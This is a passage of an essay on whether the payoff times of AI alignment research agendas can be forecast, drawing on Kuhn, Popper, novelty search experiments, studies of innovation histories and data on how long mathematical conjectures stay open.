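# Can anyone predict when preparadigmatic research will pay off? The case of AI alignment

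## What would it mean to predict when a research agenda pays off?

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, describes a collection of research directions that share this goal but work towards it in quite different ways. A research agenda is a direction that people pursue over years towards a stated goal. Researchers in interpretability, for example, experiment on trained neural networks to try to explain how the numbers inside them produce their behaviour. Researchers in agent foundations work mostly with definitions and proofs. They ask what it means for a system to have beliefs or goals, and hope that engineers can use a good theory of agents to build powerful ones safely.

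Any decision about how much money and how many people an agenda gets depends on a guess, stated or not, about what the agenda will produce and how soon. An agenda's payoff is the first result that someone outside the agenda can use to make AI systems safer. Its payoff time is the calendar time from now until that result. For interpretability, the payoff might be a tool that a company's safety team uses to catch a model concealing something. For agent foundations, it might be a theorem that changes how engineers train a model to accept correction. Either payoff time could be infinite, since an agenda may never produce such a result. Still, a few researchers, including John Wentworth, have given numerical estimates for their own agendas.

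### Research before a paradigm

Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic, an idea that comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" for an achievement that a whole scientific community recognises and that gives it model problems and solutions for a time. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Before Newton, Kuhn writes in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, several schools held rival views of light, each relied on the observations that suited it best, and every author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

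Kuhn's fuller example is electricity. He finds nearly as many theories of it in the first half of the eighteenth century as there were notable experimenters. One group took attraction and friction as the basic facts and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors, which helped explain conduction but did badly with many other effects. Without a common theory for judging which facts mattered, researchers found almost everything equally relevant and collected facts almost at random. Almost none of the early compilers mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect looked mechanical to them.

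The fluid theorists won. Several of them tried to bottle the fluid, and their attempts produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, which at least two people invented independently in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to get his version of the theory widely accepted, although the theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. A patron in 1735 who ranked the schools by how many known effects each could explain would have had no obvious reason to back the fluid theorists.

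Forecasting gets easier once a field has a paradigm, and Kuhn's explanation of why is the part of his argument that matters most for alignment. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* compares ordinary research to solving puzzles, which everyone knows have solutions. Pieces picked at random from two jigsaw boxes may have no solution, so failing to assemble them proves nothing about anyone's skill. A paradigm lets a community pick problems that it can presume solvable. Kuhn gives a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples of urgent problems that may not be puzzles, because they may have no solution.

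A paradigm also comes with rules about what counts as a solution. Someone who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light has to show, from accepted optical theory, that the numbers it produces are wavelengths. Otherwise, colleagues may conclude that the instrument measures nothing. People working under such rules can sometimes predict results in some detail. For example, several of Coulomb's contemporaries predicted what he would find when he measured electrical attraction.

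Without a paradigm, a forecaster has to ask whether the problem has a solution at all and who would certify one. Kuhn remarks that in the period before a paradigm, evidence of progress is very hard to find except within the separate schools, each of which thinks it is doing well.

Two informed people can read the same interpretability literature and disagree about whether the agenda has already paid off, let alone when it will. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes two ways people judge a result. One is whether it helps someone understand the model, and the other is whether it improves some safety-relevant measurement, where it competes with cheaper methods that never look inside the model. The same result can do well on the first and badly on the second. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) checks four common families of methods against three scientific standards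 (falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability) and finds none that meets all three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that different methods use incompatible metrics, and that researchers often report hand-picked examples without comparing them properly with simple alternatives.

Defining payoff as a result that an outsider can use settles part of this disagreement by definition. It mostly favors practical use over scientific understanding. An agenda that deepens understanding for thirty years but gives nobody a usable tool has not paid off, even if the science is good. People will still disagree about whether a given tool made a system safer, but they will share a definition of payoff.

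### Does the label fit alignment?

Agent foundations is easy to classify as preparadigmatic. Dovetail, a group that works on it, says in its wiki entry *Pre-paradigmatic* that the field has no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods, though it does have an agreed cluster of problems. *There is no royal road to alignment*, an essay by a philosopher of science, applies the label to AI safety as a whole. It also distinguishes building artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) as fast as possible, which it calls engineering, from building it safely, which it calls science.

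Other alignment researchers think their colleagues overrate Kuhn's idea of paradigms. They point out that his evidence consists largely of the case studies in his own book, and they want someone to define "paradigm" measurably and test the theory on data since the 1960s. They also think the theory fits alignment poorly, because physicists without a paradigm can disagree about what counts as an explanation, whereas alignment researchers want a particular artefact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, and mostly disagree about how to get it. They think a large engineering project such as the Apollo programme is a better model.

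The comparison with Apollo has some merit, but agreeing that we would know alignment if we saw it is weaker than agreeing on a moon landing. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects definitions that range from following the designers' intended goals to following the social norms of a community of users, and argues that the common term hides real disagreement about values. The Apollo engineers also had settled physics to work with. Kuhn gives another reason not to take comfort from the comparison. He points out that scientists can choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve, while engineers often have to take on urgent problems whatever tools they have. If alignment is engineering in that sense, a forecaster has a clearer goal but no assurance that anyone can reach it with the tools available.

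Interpretability is hard to place in either camp. Some people who prefer the Apollo comparison accept that Kuhn's account fits interpretability better than it fits the rest of alignment, because interpretability researchers at least have systems to build theories about. Tan (2024), in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, worries that researchers may not have the concepts to understand what they are seeing. He imagines an instrument whose reading rises when a system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. The instrument measures entropy, but someone without that concept would conclude that it responds to several unrelated things, as interpretability researchers often conclude about neurons.

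Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, takes the opposite view. He argues that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to recover the mechanisms inside a network, inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience. That paradigm includes the ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can spread over many neurons, as well as the practice of disabling a part to see what changes. He thinks the field is now in crisis, Kuhn's word for the stage at which unsolved anomalies pile up and people start to question the foundations. One anomaly is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "feature", the field's supposed basic unit. He grants that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could validly call it preparadigmatic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes a position between the two, arguing that many researchers in the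 area now share principles, problems and methods, but that methodological disputes remain.

In the comments on Sharkey's post, one reader guessed that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" mostly mean that the field has no *good* paradigm. Sharkey replied that he was not sure the question had much bearing on what anyone should do. That seems right for forecasting. A forecaster needs a reason to presume that the problem has a solution, and a test of success that the rival schools accept. An agenda in crisis may be about as short of both as one that never had a paradigm. Kuhn called his own distinction between fields before and after a paradigm "much too schematic", because each of the early schools already had something much like a paradigm. It makes more sense to ask how far an agenda meets the forecaster's two needs than whether it counts as pre-paradigmatic.

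### Dates, deadlines, distributions and rankings

The boldest way to predict when a research agenda will pay off is to give a date, such as 2031 for interpretability. That prediction is wrong if interpretability pays off in any other year or never does.

A probability by a deadline, such as a 30% chance that interpretability pays off by the end of 2031, is a weaker claim. No single outcome can refute it, because events with a 30% chance sometimes happen, so checking the forecaster requires many such forecasts. A full distribution gives a probability for every deadline and for the possibility that the agenda never pays off. It might put 30% on a payoff by 2031, 50% by 2040 and 75% on a payoff at any time. Quoting only the median date, 2040, would leave out the rest of the distribution, including the 25% chance of no payoff.

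A ranking is a prediction of which agenda will pay off first, or which will pay off more. It doesn't include dates, so it can be right even if the forecaster's dates are far off. Someone who expects interpretability to pay off in 2031 and agent foundations in 2040 would have the order right even if the payoffs came in 2045 and 2070, 14 and 30 years later than she predicted.

### How to score a forecaster

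Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of fifty events, the forecasts are well calibrated if fifteen of the events happen and badly calibrated if forty do.

Discrimination is how well forecasts separate what happens from what does not, regardless of their calibration. Suppose three of ten agendas pay off within five years. Forecaster A gave each of the ten a 30% chance, so his calibration is perfect, but his forecasts are useless for choosing between agendas. Forecaster B gave 60% to the three that paid off and 40% to the seven that did not. Her calibration is poor, because the events she put at 60% always happened and those she put at 40% never did. But she ranked every success above every failure, so her forecasts would be much more useful to a funder choosing among the ten.

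A base rate is how often, or how fast, similar cases have succeeded in the past. If eight of forty comparable agendas paid off within ten years, the base rate is 20%, a sensible starting estimate before learning anything about the particular case. But the rate depends on which agendas count as comparable. If only the ten that were mainly mathematical count, perhaps just one of them paid off, and the base rate would be 10%. When members of a field disagree about what kind of work they are doing, they will also disagree about which past cases resemble it.

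A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a result arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. With a hazard rate of 5% a year, about five out of a hundred agendas pay off in the first year. In the second year the 5% applies to the ninety-five that are left, so a little under five more pay off. If the rate *h* stays constant, the chance of a payoff within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

which for 5% and ten years comes to about 40%, where simple addition would have given 50%. Real hazard rates need not stay constant, of course. They might rise as tools improve or fall as the easy ideas run out.

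### Noise and width

Sceptics say that estimates of payoff time are noise. The claim has an exact version: across many agendas, the estimates have no correlation with the outcomes. A funder who learns the estimate for an agenda then knows no more than before about whether it will pay off, or how soon. (Some payoff times are infinite, which breaks the ordinary correlation between estimated and actual years. One can use a yes-or-no outcome at a deadline instead, or compare the two orderings with the agendas that never pay off in last place.)

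Suppose a forecaster sorts forty agendas into twenty that are likely to pay off and twenty that are unlikely to. If five in each group have paid off ten years later, the forecasts had no predictive value. If seven of the likely agendas and three of the unlikely ones have paid off, the correlation between forecast and outcome is about 0.23, which is weak but positive. With only forty cases, though, luck alone could easily produce that gap, so a sceptic could still doubt the forecaster's skill even with a clean record of this kind.

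An estimate of when a research agenda will pay off can be very wide and still be informative. Suppose two independent agendas have constant hazard rates of 6% and 3% a year. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 2 to 38 years for the first agenda and from about 4 to 77 years for the second. Nobody could plan a budget around either range, and nearly all of the first lies inside the second. Yet if the rates are right, the first agenda has a two in three chance of paying off before the second, because the chance of arriving first is 6/(6 + 3). Conversely, a list of confident dates, each with a margin of a year, can have no relation to what happens. A funder can use a wide estimate if it is informative, but if it is noise, she does as well by ignoring it and using the base rate.

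The sceptical case is that estimates for preparadigmatic agendas are literally noise. It rests on three premises: breakthroughs are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate totals and averages; they are undirected, so aiming at one does little to bring it about; and people recognise them only in hindsight. One reply is that informed people can still rank agendas roughly, although they can't predict dates. Another is that funders and laboratories will divide up their money and staff however good or bad the forecasts are, and any division amounts to an estimate, even if nobody writes it down.

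## Are discoveries unpredictable in principle?

Some sceptics think that discoveries are logically impossible to forecast, however much skill or data the forecaster has. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. He aimed it at Marxists and others who claimed to have found laws of history, but it applies most directly to research.

### Popper's argument and the wheel

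*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough 2021) takes the argument from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argues that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, so there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and "historicism", which needs one, fails. McDonough gives the example of Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

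For research, only the claim about the growth of knowledge matters. Popper argued that if knowledge grows, we cannot know today what we will only learn tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes the preface at length, adds that Popper claimed a formal proof elsewhere, which he published in 1982. The proof concludes that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Popper said that the argument covers events only so far as new knowledge influences them, and that economists can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. These limits don't help a research funder, who is paying for new knowledge.

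The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a more vivid version in *After Virtue*, using an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts to a companion that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, spokes and hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it himself. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a discovery that consists essentially in working out a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

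MacIntyre limits his claim to "radically" new concepts because people imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. He argues that anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas, so the concept of a flying machine was new but not radically new. His claim also covers only predictions with rational grounds, which excludes lucky prophecies.

### Contents, dates and probabilities

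Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, a column from an institute that promotes free-market economics, argues that Popper makes his claim true by definition. If "future knowledge" means things we don't know now, then we can't know any of it now. The column compares this to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The column accepts that there will probably be discoveries nobody anticipated, but argues that logic doesn't guarantee them.

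These arguments don't rule out estimating when a discovery will be made, because that doesn't require knowing its content. Fermat wrote down his last theorem in the 1630s, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s. At any time in between, a forecaster could have said exactly what would count as success, a valid proof of the theorem, without knowing how the proof would go. If she had said in 1980 that there was a 30% chance of a proof by 2000, she would not have been claiming to know any of the mathematics that Wiles later used. Popper's argument implies only that she could not have written out the proof in advance.

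Even the Stone Age forecaster could predict what an invention will do without having any idea of how it will work. For example, he could predict that within ten years somebody will find a way for two people to move a stone that now takes ten. Predicting an interpretability tool that detects when a model is concealing something is the same kind of prediction. The Mises column gives the real example of television, which people predicted at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make it.

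MacIntyre has a separate argument about mathematics that, if it worked, would count against forecasts about stated conjectures too. He imagines a program that picks out some unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove within ten years. He thinks such a program would need a general procedure for telling provable formulas from unprovable ones, and the logician Alonzo Church gave strong reasons to think that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. But Church's result concerns an infinite set of formulas. Mathematicians will prove only finitely many in the next ten years, and for any finite set there is some program that lists it correctly. Nobody knows which program that is, but Church's theorem doesn't show that we can't find out. The theorem also doesn't prevent a forecaster from being right about seven conjectures out of ten.

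So neither Popper nor MacIntyre rules out assigning a probability, or even a date, to a result that someone can specify. But if they are right that the content of future discoveries can't be predicted, the forecaster loses her best evidence about timing. An engineer can predict when a bridge will open because she can list the remaining steps and knows roughly how long each one takes. A forecaster can't make that list when some of the steps are ideas nobody has had yet. She has to rely on how long similar problems took, how many people are working on this one, and whether partial results are arriving. Such evidence can support a wide probability distribution over dates, but rarely a confident prediction of one.

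Forecasting gets harder still when nobody can state the question. Much of agent foundations is in this position, because part of the work is finding out which theorem would be worth proving. A forecaster can still avoid Popper's contradiction, because a payoff is defined by who uses a result and she doesn't have to predict its content. People can check in 2040 whether "some engineer outside the agenda will use a result from it by 2040" was true, whatever the result is. But she no longer knows what would count as a partial result, or whether the problem is one of Kuhn's puzzles and has a solution, so nearly all of her estimate has to come from the base rate for comparable agendas.

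MacIntyre's own concessions support this use of rates. He accepts that historians can explain why some periods produce more discoveries than others, even though nobody could have predicted the particular discoveries. A rate of discovery might likewise be steady enough to forecast from. But if two agendas both lack a stated question and fall in the same comparison class, they have the same base rate, so the sceptic is right that the estimates can't help anyone choose between them.

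### Novelty search

A different sceptical argument is that pursuing a result does little to bring it about. If that's right, an agenda's stated goal is a poor guide to what the agenda will produce. The computer scientists Stanley and Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that great achievements don't come from setting an ambitious goal and measuring progress towards it. Their argument starts from novelty search, an algorithm they tested on simulated robots in a maze (*Abandoning Objectives*, 2011).

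A small neural network controls each robot. The robot has sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and a fixed amount of time to move. The usual way to evolve a good controller is to score each one by how close its robot finishes to the goal, breed from the high scorers with small random changes, and repeat. Novelty search keeps the breeding and changes the score:

1. It runs each controller and records the robot's behaviour, which in the maze means only the place where the robot stopped.
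2. It compares that place with the places where other robots stopped, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time.
3. It computes a novelty score, the average distance to the *k* nearest of those places: ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]. Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of *x*, and in the maze "dist" is squared distance.
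4. If the score is above a threshold, the behaviour goes into the archive, so later robots get less credit for repeating it.
5. The controllers with the highest novelty scores reproduce, and their networks can gain new nodes and connections over the generations.

The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop. A robot that gets stuck in an unexplored corner can score as well as one that reaches the goal.

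Lehman and Stanley tried this on a medium maze and a hard maze. Both have dead ends that lead towards the goal, and in the hard one a robot has to move well away from the goal before reaching it. They also ran a version that chose parents at random. Later they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could wander off into empty space.

| Maze | Runs per method | Solved when rewarding closeness | Solved with random selection | Solved when rewarding novelty |
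|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 21 | 40 |
| Hard | 40 | 3 | 4 | 39 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 100 | 2 | not reported | 5 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 robot trials, compared with 56,334 for the closeness score. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than choosing parents at random. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, with 50 runs per method. Robots evolved by novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those evolved by rewarding distance walked. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from rewarding distance walked 6.8 metres.

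*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar pattern on mazes designed to be harder still. In the hardest maze, rewarding closeness to the goal produced a solution in none of 100 runs, novelty search in 48, and a variant that rewards behaviour departing from the trend of earlier generations in 67.

These results show that measuring progress by resemblance to the goal can be worse than useless. They don't show that undirected search is unpredictable. Anyone who had seen novelty search solve the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs could have bet safely on the next run. She could even have said something about timing. The successful runs took 35,109 trials on average, with a standard deviation of 30,236. A constant hazard rate gives a standard deviation equal to the mean, so the spread was about what that simple model would lead one to expect. Nobody steered the search towards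 the goal, and its payoff time still had a usable distribution. (Research funders don't get to rerun the same agenda forty times, of course, so they have to estimate such a distribution from agendas that are only roughly alike.)

### How far the maze generalises

Lehman and Stanley chose a maze that would defeat the method they were criticising. They say they wanted a "deceptive" problem, meaning one where pursuing a higher score leads away from the solution. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls both maps deceptive by design, because selecting robots by their closeness to the goal discards those that are on the way to the solution. The maze has remained a standard test, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses it as a representative benchmark. But because Lehman and Stanley chose the maze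 to make the method fail, the result doesn't show how often the method fails on other problems.

Better objectives may also be enough. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the maze's single score into many, such as the reward a robot collects in each quarter of the maze. It then chooses parents by lexicase selection, which filters candidates on one objective after another in random order. Performance improved as the number of objectives grew. With 16 and 64 objectives, the method did better than MAP-Elites, an algorithm that deliberately preserves a variety of behaviours. This would suggest that funders track many partial measures of progress rather than abandon goals.

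Novelty search also relies on its designers to choose a good way to tell behaviours apart, even though it searches "without a goal". Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it stops, and the goal of the maze is also a place. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots on opposite sides of the maze could look identical, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. In a preparadigmatic field, researchers disagree about which way of telling behaviours apart is good.

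The maze with missing walls is the worst case for anyone who wants to apply novelty search to research. With unlimited space outside the maze, a robot can always be novel by stopping somewhere new, without learning anything about walls. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs. *Review Essay*, a long review of Stanley and Lehman's book, makes the general point that the chance of finding anything you want falls as the space grows, and the space of possible research papers has no known boundary. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than search with an objective. But rewarding closeness to the goal worked in only 2 of 100 runs in the same maze, so the failure of novelty search doesn't show that aiming for the goal would have worked.

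### Stepping stones

Stanley and Lehman need a reason to think that real research resembles the hard maze. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* gives one, making the general claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information a measure of closeness to it provides. The steps that lead to a distant goal, which they call stepping stones, usually look nothing like the goal.

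Their favourite evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes it as an online community whose members evolve images, share them and build on each other's. A visitor saw 15 similar pictures and clicked on the one she found most interesting, and the site then generated variations on it. SPE's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, a reprinted magazine article, reports that in 2007 Stanley was playing with a picture of an alien when it turned into a race car. He hadn't been trying to make a car, and someone trying to make one would have had no reason to start from an alien.

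That story alone is weak evidence, because if we look only at successful pictures, we will always find some ancestors that look irrelevant. A test that starts with a goal is more persuasive. Picbreeder's users had bred a picture of a skull, so the site's method could produce one. But when researchers gave an algorithm the skull as a target and rewarded resemblance to it, the best results were typically still poor after 30,000 generations. Aiming at the goal failed even though the goal was known to be reachable. However, the test measured progress by resemblance between images, and a research manager would hope to have a better measure.

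*Review Essay* gives the similar historical example of the vacuum tube, which engineers first used to detect radio signals. ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, needed more than 18,000 of them. Somebody who wanted to build a computer in 1900 would have had no obvious reason to work on radio receivers. Stanley and Lehman also point out that nobody in the early twentieth century could have predicted that jazz and blues would lead to rock and roll, and that nobody was trying to create it.

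The standard counterexamples are the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, where governments set an ambitious goal, spent heavily and reached it within a few years. Stanley and Lehman accept that modest objectives work all the time. *Review Essay* argues in their defence that by the time of NASA's space programme, engineers could break much of the remaining work into problems they knew how to attack. They could not have done so in 1865, when Jules Verne suggested, not entirely seriously, firing people into space from a giant cannon. The Manhattan Project fits the same account. A government that set out to build an atomic bomb in 1900 would not have known which physicists to hire. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

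This defence risks being circular. If any goal reached by aiming at it counts as "modest" afterwards, nothing could refute the claim about ambitious goals. The claim becomes useful if a forecaster asks beforehand whether informed people can already list the remaining steps and say how they would attack each one. If they can, the agenda is closer to Apollo, and its stated goal is good evidence about what it will produce; otherwise it is closer to the hard maze. An agenda that fails this test can pass it later, as rocketry did between Verne and NASA, and a forecaster should then expect her estimates to narrow.

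### Tracing innovations backwards

Two American studies from the 1960s tried to measure how much undirected research contributes to useful technology, and reached nearly opposite answers. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced the research and engineering advances behind about twenty weapons systems. Its investigators identified roughly 700 advances, which they called "events". They classified 91% as technology and 9% as science, and attributed only 0.3%, or about two events, to undirected science.

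The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then paid for a study called TRACES. It looked at five innovations, including the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video tape recorder. It found 341 key events behind them and classed about 70% as "nonmission" research, done without the eventual application in mind.

Much of the gap comes from how far back each team looked. Hindsight mostly covered the twenty years or so before a system, while TRACES went back about fifty years and sometimes further. In the TRACES histories, nonmission research was most frequent between twenty and thirty years before the innovation, so a twenty-year limit would have excluded the peak. People working on a technology in its last two decades of development mostly know what they are trying to build, but they rely on earlier results from researchers who didn't have that technology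 in mind.

The look-back can't explain everything, because the teams also chose different kinds of innovation and defined events differently. Each sponsor also got the answer that suited it. And because both teams started from successes, neither could say how many undirected projects led nowhere, so a funder can't use their results to work out the odds for a new one. "Undirected" is also misleading for much of this research. A chemist who studies the structure of steroids with no thought of contraception still has a definite question, and a colleague might reasonably forecast when she will answer it. But nobody can easily forecast that the answer will matter to someone making a pill. The definition of payoff requires that outside use, so for an agenda like hers, the payoff time may be far harder to estimate than the time to the next good result.

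### How often research ends up somewhere else

Stories of accidental discovery are easy to collect. *Review Essay* mentions Percy Spencer, who invented the microwave oven after a radar set melted the candy bar in his pocket, and the chemist who found saccharin because he ate bread without washing his hands. Such stories give no idea of how common accidents are, because nobody writes up the afternoons when the candy bar melted and nothing came of it. (Other people had noticed the effect before Spencer. He was the first to investigate it.)

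Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy, has pointed out that "serendipity" covers several different things. A researcher may look for one thing and find another, or find what she was looking for by a route she didn't expect. She may also have no particular problem in mind and solve one that somebody already has, or one that arises only later. These differences matter to a forecaster because a forecast that a researcher will reach her stated goal is still correct if she gets there by an unexpected route, and is wrong only if she finds something else instead.

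Pierre Azoulay and colleagues estimated how often that happens in medical research by linking grants from the US National Institutes of Health to later patents by drug and biotechnology companies. They found that roughly half of the patents the funding produced were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Some of those results may not have surprised the scientists, since biologists often know that a mechanism matters in several diseases. Still, a funder who counted only patents for the intended disease would have missed about half of the patents her money produced.

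The same figure is also evidence that aiming research at a disease has some effect. About half of the patents were for the disease the grant targeted. There are dozens of disease areas, so if a grant's aim had no influence on where its results were useful, only a few per cent of the patents would have matched.

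## What do heavy tails do to an estimate of payoff time?

The sizes of research payoffs can be heavy-tailed without the waiting times being heavy-tailed, and vice versa. Sizes are heavy-tailed if a few huge payoffs make up most of the total value, and waiting times are heavy-tailed if a few extremely long waits account for most of the average wait. A weekly lottery, for example, has very unequal prizes but regular draws. Sceptics often overlook this distinction when they argue that, because a small share of results accounts for much of the value of all research, nobody can estimate when the next important result will arrive.

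### How unequal results are

Nobody has a good measure of what a result is worth, so most studies count citations. *How Popular is Your Paper?* covers 783,339 papers from 1981, which had 6,716,198 citations by June 1997, an average of fewer than nine each. Among the most cited papers, the number with *x* citations follows a power law, falling roughly as 1/*x*³, so about an eighth as many papers have 2*x* citations as have *x*.

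Later studies mostly found less extreme tails. *Power laws in citation distributions* (2014) rejects the power law in about half of scientific fields, and finds that where a power law is plausible, it usually covers less than 1% of papers. Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, got better fits from a modified power law or from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. *Scientometric engineering* (2021) also favours the lognormal, except for about the top one in 100,000 papers. Results are very unequal under either distribution, but the choice matters because some power laws have an infinite mean and a lognormal never does.

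Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) published the best-known study of when big results arrive, *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They selected 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no long gaps. They put each physicist's papers in order and found the one with the most citations ten years after publication. That paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

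Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper early or in mid-career, within about 20 years of their first paper. To test whether this reflected a creative peak, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, keeping the publication dates fixed. The shuffled careers had the same pattern, so the number of papers people wrote at each stage explains the timing. Sinatra and colleagues found the same in six other disciplines.

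Under the random-impact rule, citations don't build up before a physicist's biggest paper, so colleagues get no warning. That supports the sceptic, but the rule also suggests that waiting times have thin tails. If each paper has a 2% chance of passing some high bar, the average wait is 50 papers, and the chance of waiting more than 200 is 0.98²⁰⁰, or under 2%. These numbers don't depend on how much the papers that pass the bar differ in impact.

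Sinatra and colleagues also found that citations don't depend only on luck. They model a paper's citations as *Q* × *p*, where *p*, the project's potential, is drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone, and *Q* is specific to the scientist and stays about constant through a career. They estimate that *p* accounts for roughly four-fifths of the variance in the logarithm of citations and *Q* for the rest. A track record therefore helps somewhat in predicting how big a scientist's results will be, but not which of her papers will be the biggest.

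*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) qualifies the rule. Among 20,040 scientists, a scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. About 90% of the scientists had at least one "hot streak", most often lasting around four years, and the streaks began at random. So the hazard rate is not quite constant, and a funder who has just seen an unusually good result from someone has some reason to expect another soon. However, both studies measure use by other researchers, while a payoff requires use by someone outside the agenda.

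### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures are a cleaner test of waiting times, because we usually know when each was posed and settled. Trefethen (2026), in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, dates the Poincaré conjecture to 1904 and its proof to 2002, a wait of 98 years, compared with 357 for Fermat's Last Theorem. Two famous cases can't show how common such waits are.

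AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, compiled a larger collection of conjectures from Wikipedia, which Bergal (2020) reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. Averaging only the solved conjectures would make waits look too short, so the group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which also uses the open ones. For each age at which someone solved a conjecture, the estimator takes all the conjectures known to have stayed open until that age and calculates the share that were not solved then. Multiplying the shares for every age up to a given one gives the estimated chance that a conjecture is still open after that long.

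An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. On this curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year, or 6% in any ten years, however old it is. If waiting times were heavy-tailed, that chance would fall as the conjecture aged, and the curve would flatten out. The close fit is therefore some evidence against the sceptic's claim about time.

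The evidence from conjectures is limited. Bergal warns that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make waits look shorter than they are. People may also remember conjectures because they were hard, which would make waits look longer. For example, a conjecture proved within two weeks is unlikely to get its own Wikipedia entry. The rate at which conjectures are settled may also change, now that AI systems are helping to settle open problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers containing 717 records of such problems, of which 103 remain open.

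*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) analysed 144 conjectures from the same source, of which 60 had been settled. Hisano and Sornette estimated that an open conjecture has a constant chance of about 1% a year of being settled, which gives an average wait of 100 years, but they think the data are too poor for firm conclusions. One problem is that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, so few are old enough to have waited 300 years. A simple tally of waits would therefore have a thin tail even if the true distribution didn't. The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids that distortion by using, at each age, only the conjectures that have reached it, but very few remain at high ages. Hisano and Sornette also tried three other distributions, including one with a power-law tail, and found no significant difference in fit.

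Hisano and Sornette nevertheless offered a forecast for P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They put the chance of an answer by 2024 at 41%. Two *New Scientist* writers had put it at about 50%, based on 18 solved problems. Trefethen confirms that the problem was still open in August 2026, which on its own is weak evidence against either forecast.

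The 41% looks wrong for a different reason. A rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But by 2012, the first 41 of those years had already passed without an answer. With a constant hazard rate, only the remaining 12 years count, and they give about 11%. Hisano and Sornette say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but letting the rate grow by 2% a year from 2012 raises the probability only to about 13%.

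### When the average wait is infinite

Suppose that waiting times for research agendas are heavy-tailed after all. A simple and rather extreme case is one in which an agenda that has already waited *t*₀ years has the following chance of still waiting at time *t*:

*S*(*t*) = *t*₀/*t*

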